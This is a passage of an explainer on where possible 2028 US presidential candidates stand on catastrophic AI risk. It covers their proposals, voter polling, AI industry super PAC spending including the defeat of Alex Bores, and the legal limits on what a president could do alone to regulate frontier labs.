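| **Marco Rubio** (R) | | | | | |
| **Ron DeSantis** (R) | | | | | State (Nov 2025) |
| **Gavin Newsom** (D) | Yes, signed a law on it (Sept 2025) | Yes, voluntary so far (Sept 2026) | His officials suggest a possible cap on self-improvement (Nov 2026) | | Both (Sept 2026) |
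| **Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez** (D) | | | Pause on new data centres (March 2026) | | Federal (March 2026) |
| **Jon Ossoff** (D) | Yes (Sept 2026) | Federal inspectors in laboratories (Sept 2026) | | Yes (Sept 2026) | Federal (Sept 2026) |
| **Kamala Harris** (D) | Yes, along with everyday harms (Nov 2023) | Backed the tests in Biden's order (2023) | | Voluntary norms for military AI (Nov 2023) | Federal (2023) |
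| **Pete Buttigieg** (D) | "Of course" (Sept 2026) | A regulator like those for aviation and nuclear power (Sept 2026) | | | Federal (Sept 2026) |
| **Josh Shapiro** (D) | | Independent oversight (Sept 2026) | | Wants international "collaboration" (Sept 2026) | Mainly federal (Sept 2026) |
| **Mark Kelly** (D) | | | | | Federal (Sept 2026) |

Only Ossoff has asked for a treaty. None of the ten candidates appears to have proposed a pause in training frontier models or endorsed a ban on superintelligence.

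### The Republicans

Vance has attacked the motives of people who warn about AI more than the warnings themselves. He suspects that big companies want rules to shut out small ones, a view that has hardly changed since his speech in Paris in February 2025. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) lists the four priorities he set out in that speech: keeping America's lead, resisting excessive regulation, preventing ideological censorship by AI, and making sure workers benefit. Catastrophic risk was not among them. He also said that AI "will never replace human beings", but that is a claim about jobs, and voters can't learn from it what he would do about an AI agent that escapes.

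His distrust of large companies could still lead him towards regulation. A president who believes a few firms are gaining too much power might want inspectors in their laboratories, provided the firms had not written the rules. So far he has preferred to work with the companies, and he reportedly helped bring Jensen Huang back as Nvidia's chief executive in November.

Rubio's position on AI is the hardest to determine. As secretary of state he has dealt with AI mainly as a matter of alliances and supply chains. In December 2025 his department launched Pax Silica, a partnership with Japan, South Korea and other countries to secure the supply of chips and minerals. In mid-2025 an impostor used an AI imitation of his voice to contact foreign ministers. Neither the partnership nor the impersonation shows whether he thinks people could lose control of AI. He told Vanity Fair in 2025 that he would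 support Vance if Vance ran, though that was before the midterms.

DeSantis, the governor of Florida, has opposed Trump on who should regulate AI. In November 2025 he called a proposal to stop states from doing so a subsidy to big technology companies. The next month he proposed an AI "bill of rights" for Florida, with parental controls on chatbots, protection against the unauthorised use of a person's likeness, and limits on what data centres could cost other electricity customers. He has denounced the idea that AI should supplant humans, but his proposals concern children, fraud and electricity bills, and would not require developers to test whether their models can help make a weapon.

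Two Republican senators who may also run have gone further, in opposite directions. Josh Hawley of Missouri has a bill that would make developers submit advanced systems for federal evaluation. Ted Cruz of Texas proposed in September 2025 letting AI companies apply for exemptions from existing federal rules. If both ran, the party would have to argue about catastrophic risk, an argument Trump has mostly prevented by calling the danger a hoax.

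### The Democrats

Most of the Democratic positions date from ten days in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had helped to train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (Beeton, 2026) cites a count of 22 politicians, all but three of them Democrats, who responded to him within a day by calling for legislation. Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, and Trump's "hoax" posts two days later gave Democrats something to oppose. Positions adopted that quickly may not last, and several are a sentence or two long.

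Newsom has done the most in office. He signed California's frontier AI law and two later laws on independent auditors. In November his officials recommended shutdown powers and a possible cap on recursive self-improvement, but he leaves office in January, before legislators can act on either. He can campaign on these ideas without having to enforce them on companies that employ many Californians.

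Ossoff, a senator from Georgia, has made the broadest demand. At a rally on the weekend of 12 September, he said that a capable president would "rush inspectors into frontier labs", prepare the country for bioterrorism, demand a law from Congress and lead the world towards a treaty. He has not explained what the inspectors would look for or what the treaty would limit. Inspections and a treaty do fit together, though, because a government that inspects its own labs has something to offer a rival that wants proof of compliance.

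Buttigieg, a former transportation secretary, told NBC on 13 September that "of course" AI poses a threat to humanity, and called for regulation like that of aviation or nuclear energy. In the United States, a new type of airliner needs government certification before it can carry passengers, and a nuclear plant needs a licence to operate. Applying either model to AI would require official approval before release, which is far stricter than anything in California's laws. Buttigieg hasn't made clear whether he wants that. In June 2021, a safety agency in his department set a smaller precedent by ordering companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems.

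Harris's position is the oldest, dating from a speech she gave in London on 1 November 2023, when she was vice president. She named AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-designed biological weapons as existential threats, and asked her audience to take everyday harms just as seriously, such as a faulty algorithm that makes an elderly patient lose his health cover. She also announced the American AI safety institute that has since become CAISI. The speech predates AI agents that can break into a company's computer systems, so it is weak evidence of what she would do in 2029.

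Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania, said on 17 September that federal rules should require independent oversight and transparency and "prioritize safety above all else". Colvin reports that Shapiro also pointed to his own executive order on AI, but that order covers how the state government uses the technology, not how companies develop it. He has also welcomed the industry's construction projects, including a $20 billion investment by Amazon in 2025.

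Kelly, a senator from Arizona, was among those who answered Coxon. But the bill he promised that month concerns jobs. It would require AI companies to pay into a fund for workers whose lives the technology disrupts. He had proposed a similar fund a year earlier.

Some Democrats not listed in the table have said more about catastrophe than several who are. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona calls AI "a true existential threat" and wants a select committee on it. Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut said the companies are racing blindly to build "a death machine", though he thinks regulation could let research continue safely. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois, one of the three states with a frontier AI law, urged the federal government to act immediately. Representative Ro Khanna wants a temporary ban on recursive self-improvement, a federal agency to certify models, and criminal penalties for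 releasing a model without a certificate.

### Jobs and data centres come first

Voters heard much more about data centres than about escaped agents in 2026. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) reports that opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November, and that Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or their buildings. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by Stokel-Walker, 42 per cent of registered voters said limiting construction of AI data centres was very important to them or their most important issue.

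The two subjects overlap less than campaign speeches suggest. The national halt to data centre construction that Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders proposed would eventually restrict the largest training runs, but companies could keep training models in their existing data centres. A local ban would probably move construction to another county. Kelly's fund would help someone who lost a job to AI but would do nothing to prevent an attack by an AI agent. According to Fortune, when Barack Obama urged Democrats in September to campaign on AI, he asked for a safety plan first, but most of what he then described concerned children and jobs.

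Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the state's RAISE Act, thinks people direct all their worries about AI into the fight over data centres because it is the first part of the subject they can vote on. That is plausible, and it means a candidate can satisfy many anxious voters just by opposing a data centre.

Catastrophic risk did come up in one important Senate race. In Michigan, the Democratic nominee, Abdul El-Sayed, wanted to halt frontier research and create a new regulator. His Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, wrote that "we must slow down development of AI" so that the government could catch up. He wrote this two days after Amodei's warning, on the same day Trump called the danger a hoax, so a Republican candidate can disagree with the president on this issue.

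### What each party's voters think

In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked about 5,000 adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Some 51 per cent of Democrats and 50 per cent of Republicans said they were more concerned, according to Pew's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. When Pew repeated the question in June 2026, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to give that answer.

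A larger gap appeared after the events of September. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, gives the main results:

| | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in the US is developing too quickly | 64% | 76% | 54% |

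The 22-point gap is far too large to be sampling error, but a majority of Republicans still disagree with Trump's view that the country should not slow down. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares in both parties. The question did not mention any trade-offs, and about as many adults gave the same answer about protecting workers. So the poll doesn't show that voters would put human control ahead of jobs or a lead over China.

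Neither party has persuaded most people that it would handle AI better. In the same poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more, 21 per cent the Republicans, and 39 per cent trusted neither. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

Democrats who want regulation also doubt that the present government can provide it. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that, in a February 2026 survey, Democrats had become less confident than Republicans that the federal government would regulate AI effectively. People tend to trust a government less when the other party runs it, so this may reverse if a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028.

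### The money, and the defeat of Alex Bores

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in 2026. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future began in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and investors in the company. It says it supports regulation but wants Congress rather than the states to lead. Public First, which favours stricter rules, started a few months later to oppose it. Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million.

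Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company barred spending this money on elections, whereas *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) describes the groups that supported Bores as partly funded by Anthropic. A donation that pays for lobbying can free another donor's money for advertisements.

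Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations from AI companies and their leading figures at more than $180 million before the midterms. That total covers both sides and counts donations, not spending. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million (42 per cent) on one candidate.

That candidate was Bores, who was running for a Democratic seat in Manhattan. By mid-June Leading the Future had spent $7.6 million against him, and opposing groups had spent more than $10 million supporting him. His rivals used the spending to portray him as Anthropic's pawn in a corporate feud. He lost on 23 June to another state legislator, Micah Lasher.

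Bores's defeat shows more about how a local race can turn on a candidate's backers than about the popularity of AI safety. Voters were not choosing between regulation and no regulation, because Lasher had also supported the RAISE Act. Brad Carson, who runs Public First, said before the vote, "We win either way." Bores also had more money behind him than against him, so his loss does not show that the industry can defeat anyone who regulates it, though some candidates in other races did fear similar spending.

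The industry's advertisements often avoided the subject. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found one that praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting Trump's movement and another that praised a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". The networks became more cautious after the primaries, and only 5 per cent of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future still had $34 million in cash and had moved more than $30 million through new companies in Delaware. A watchdog says those transfers broke disclosure rules.

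Both sides will probably spend again in 2028. The day after the midterms, Chris Lehane called AI "the number-one issue" of the next presidential election (Lehane 2026, *Special Edition*). He is head of global affairs at OpenAI, which has a great deal at stake in that election. He also wrote that AI is changing so fast that the defining issues may not be visible yet, which is hard to dispute. If the length of hacking task that models can complete keeps doubling every five months, it will grow about 32-fold by the next inauguration.

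### The French election of 2027

France will choose a president in the spring of 2027, and Emmanuel Macron cannot run for a third consecutive term. French politicians have mostly treated AI as a question of investment, public services and independence from American companies. Gabriel Attal, a contender and former prime minister, promoted an AI assistant for civil servants in 2024. No leading contender appears to have made a detailed proposal about catastrophic risk. The winner will still have a vote on any change to the EU's AI Act, so French voters have as much reason as Americans to ask candidates about that risk.

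### What a president could do alone

An executive order directs federal agencies. It can bind a private company only if Congress has already given the president some power over that company, so a candidate who wins could keep some promises by executive order but would need Congress to pass a law for others.

On the first day in office, a new president could order CAISI to publish its test results and tell agencies to buy AI only from companies that pass an independent audit. The president could extend export controls from chips to the parameters of powerful models, as Biden briefly did. The president could also require companies to report their safety tests, as Biden did under the Defense Production Act, if Congress keeps renewing that law. A successor could remove any of these measures just as quickly.

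Ossoff's inspectors would have difficulty entering a laboratory without the company's consent. In 1978 the Supreme Court decided in *Marshall v. Barlow's* that workplace-safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. A president could send inspectors to companies that agree, and Anthropic has offered outside evaluators continuous access. The government would need a law authorising inspections, and probably a warrant, to inspect a company that refused.

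Stopping a dangerous training run would be even harder. President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, but the Supreme Court made him return them because Congress had not authorised the seizure. A president who ordered a laboratory to shut down would face the same objection.

Emergency laws might help, but nobody has tested them on a case like this. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 requires a threat that comes largely from abroad, which fits a Chinese hacking campaign much better than an accident in San Francisco. In February 2026 the Supreme Court read that law narrowly, ruling that it does not authorise tariffs. The Communications Act of 1934 lets a president who proclaims a threat of war close facilities for wire communication, but a court would have to decide whether a data centre counts as such a facility. An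 informal request would be faster, and OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 when the White House asked, but this approach works only if the company is willing to cooperate.

Congress would have to create Buttigieg's regulator or Khanna's certificates, pay for the staff, and set criminal penalties. Only Congress or a court could override state laws such as California's. Because of the Senate's 60-vote threshold, even a president whose party controlled both houses would probably need votes from the other party.

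Presidents often avoid the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs by signing executive agreements instead, and Trump agreed to the incident channel with China without one. Such an agreement can commit the government to share information, but it usually cannot create new duties for private companies unless a law authorizes them. A president could therefore open talks with Beijing in their first week in office, but could not guarantee that American developers would obey a limit on training until Congress makes it law.
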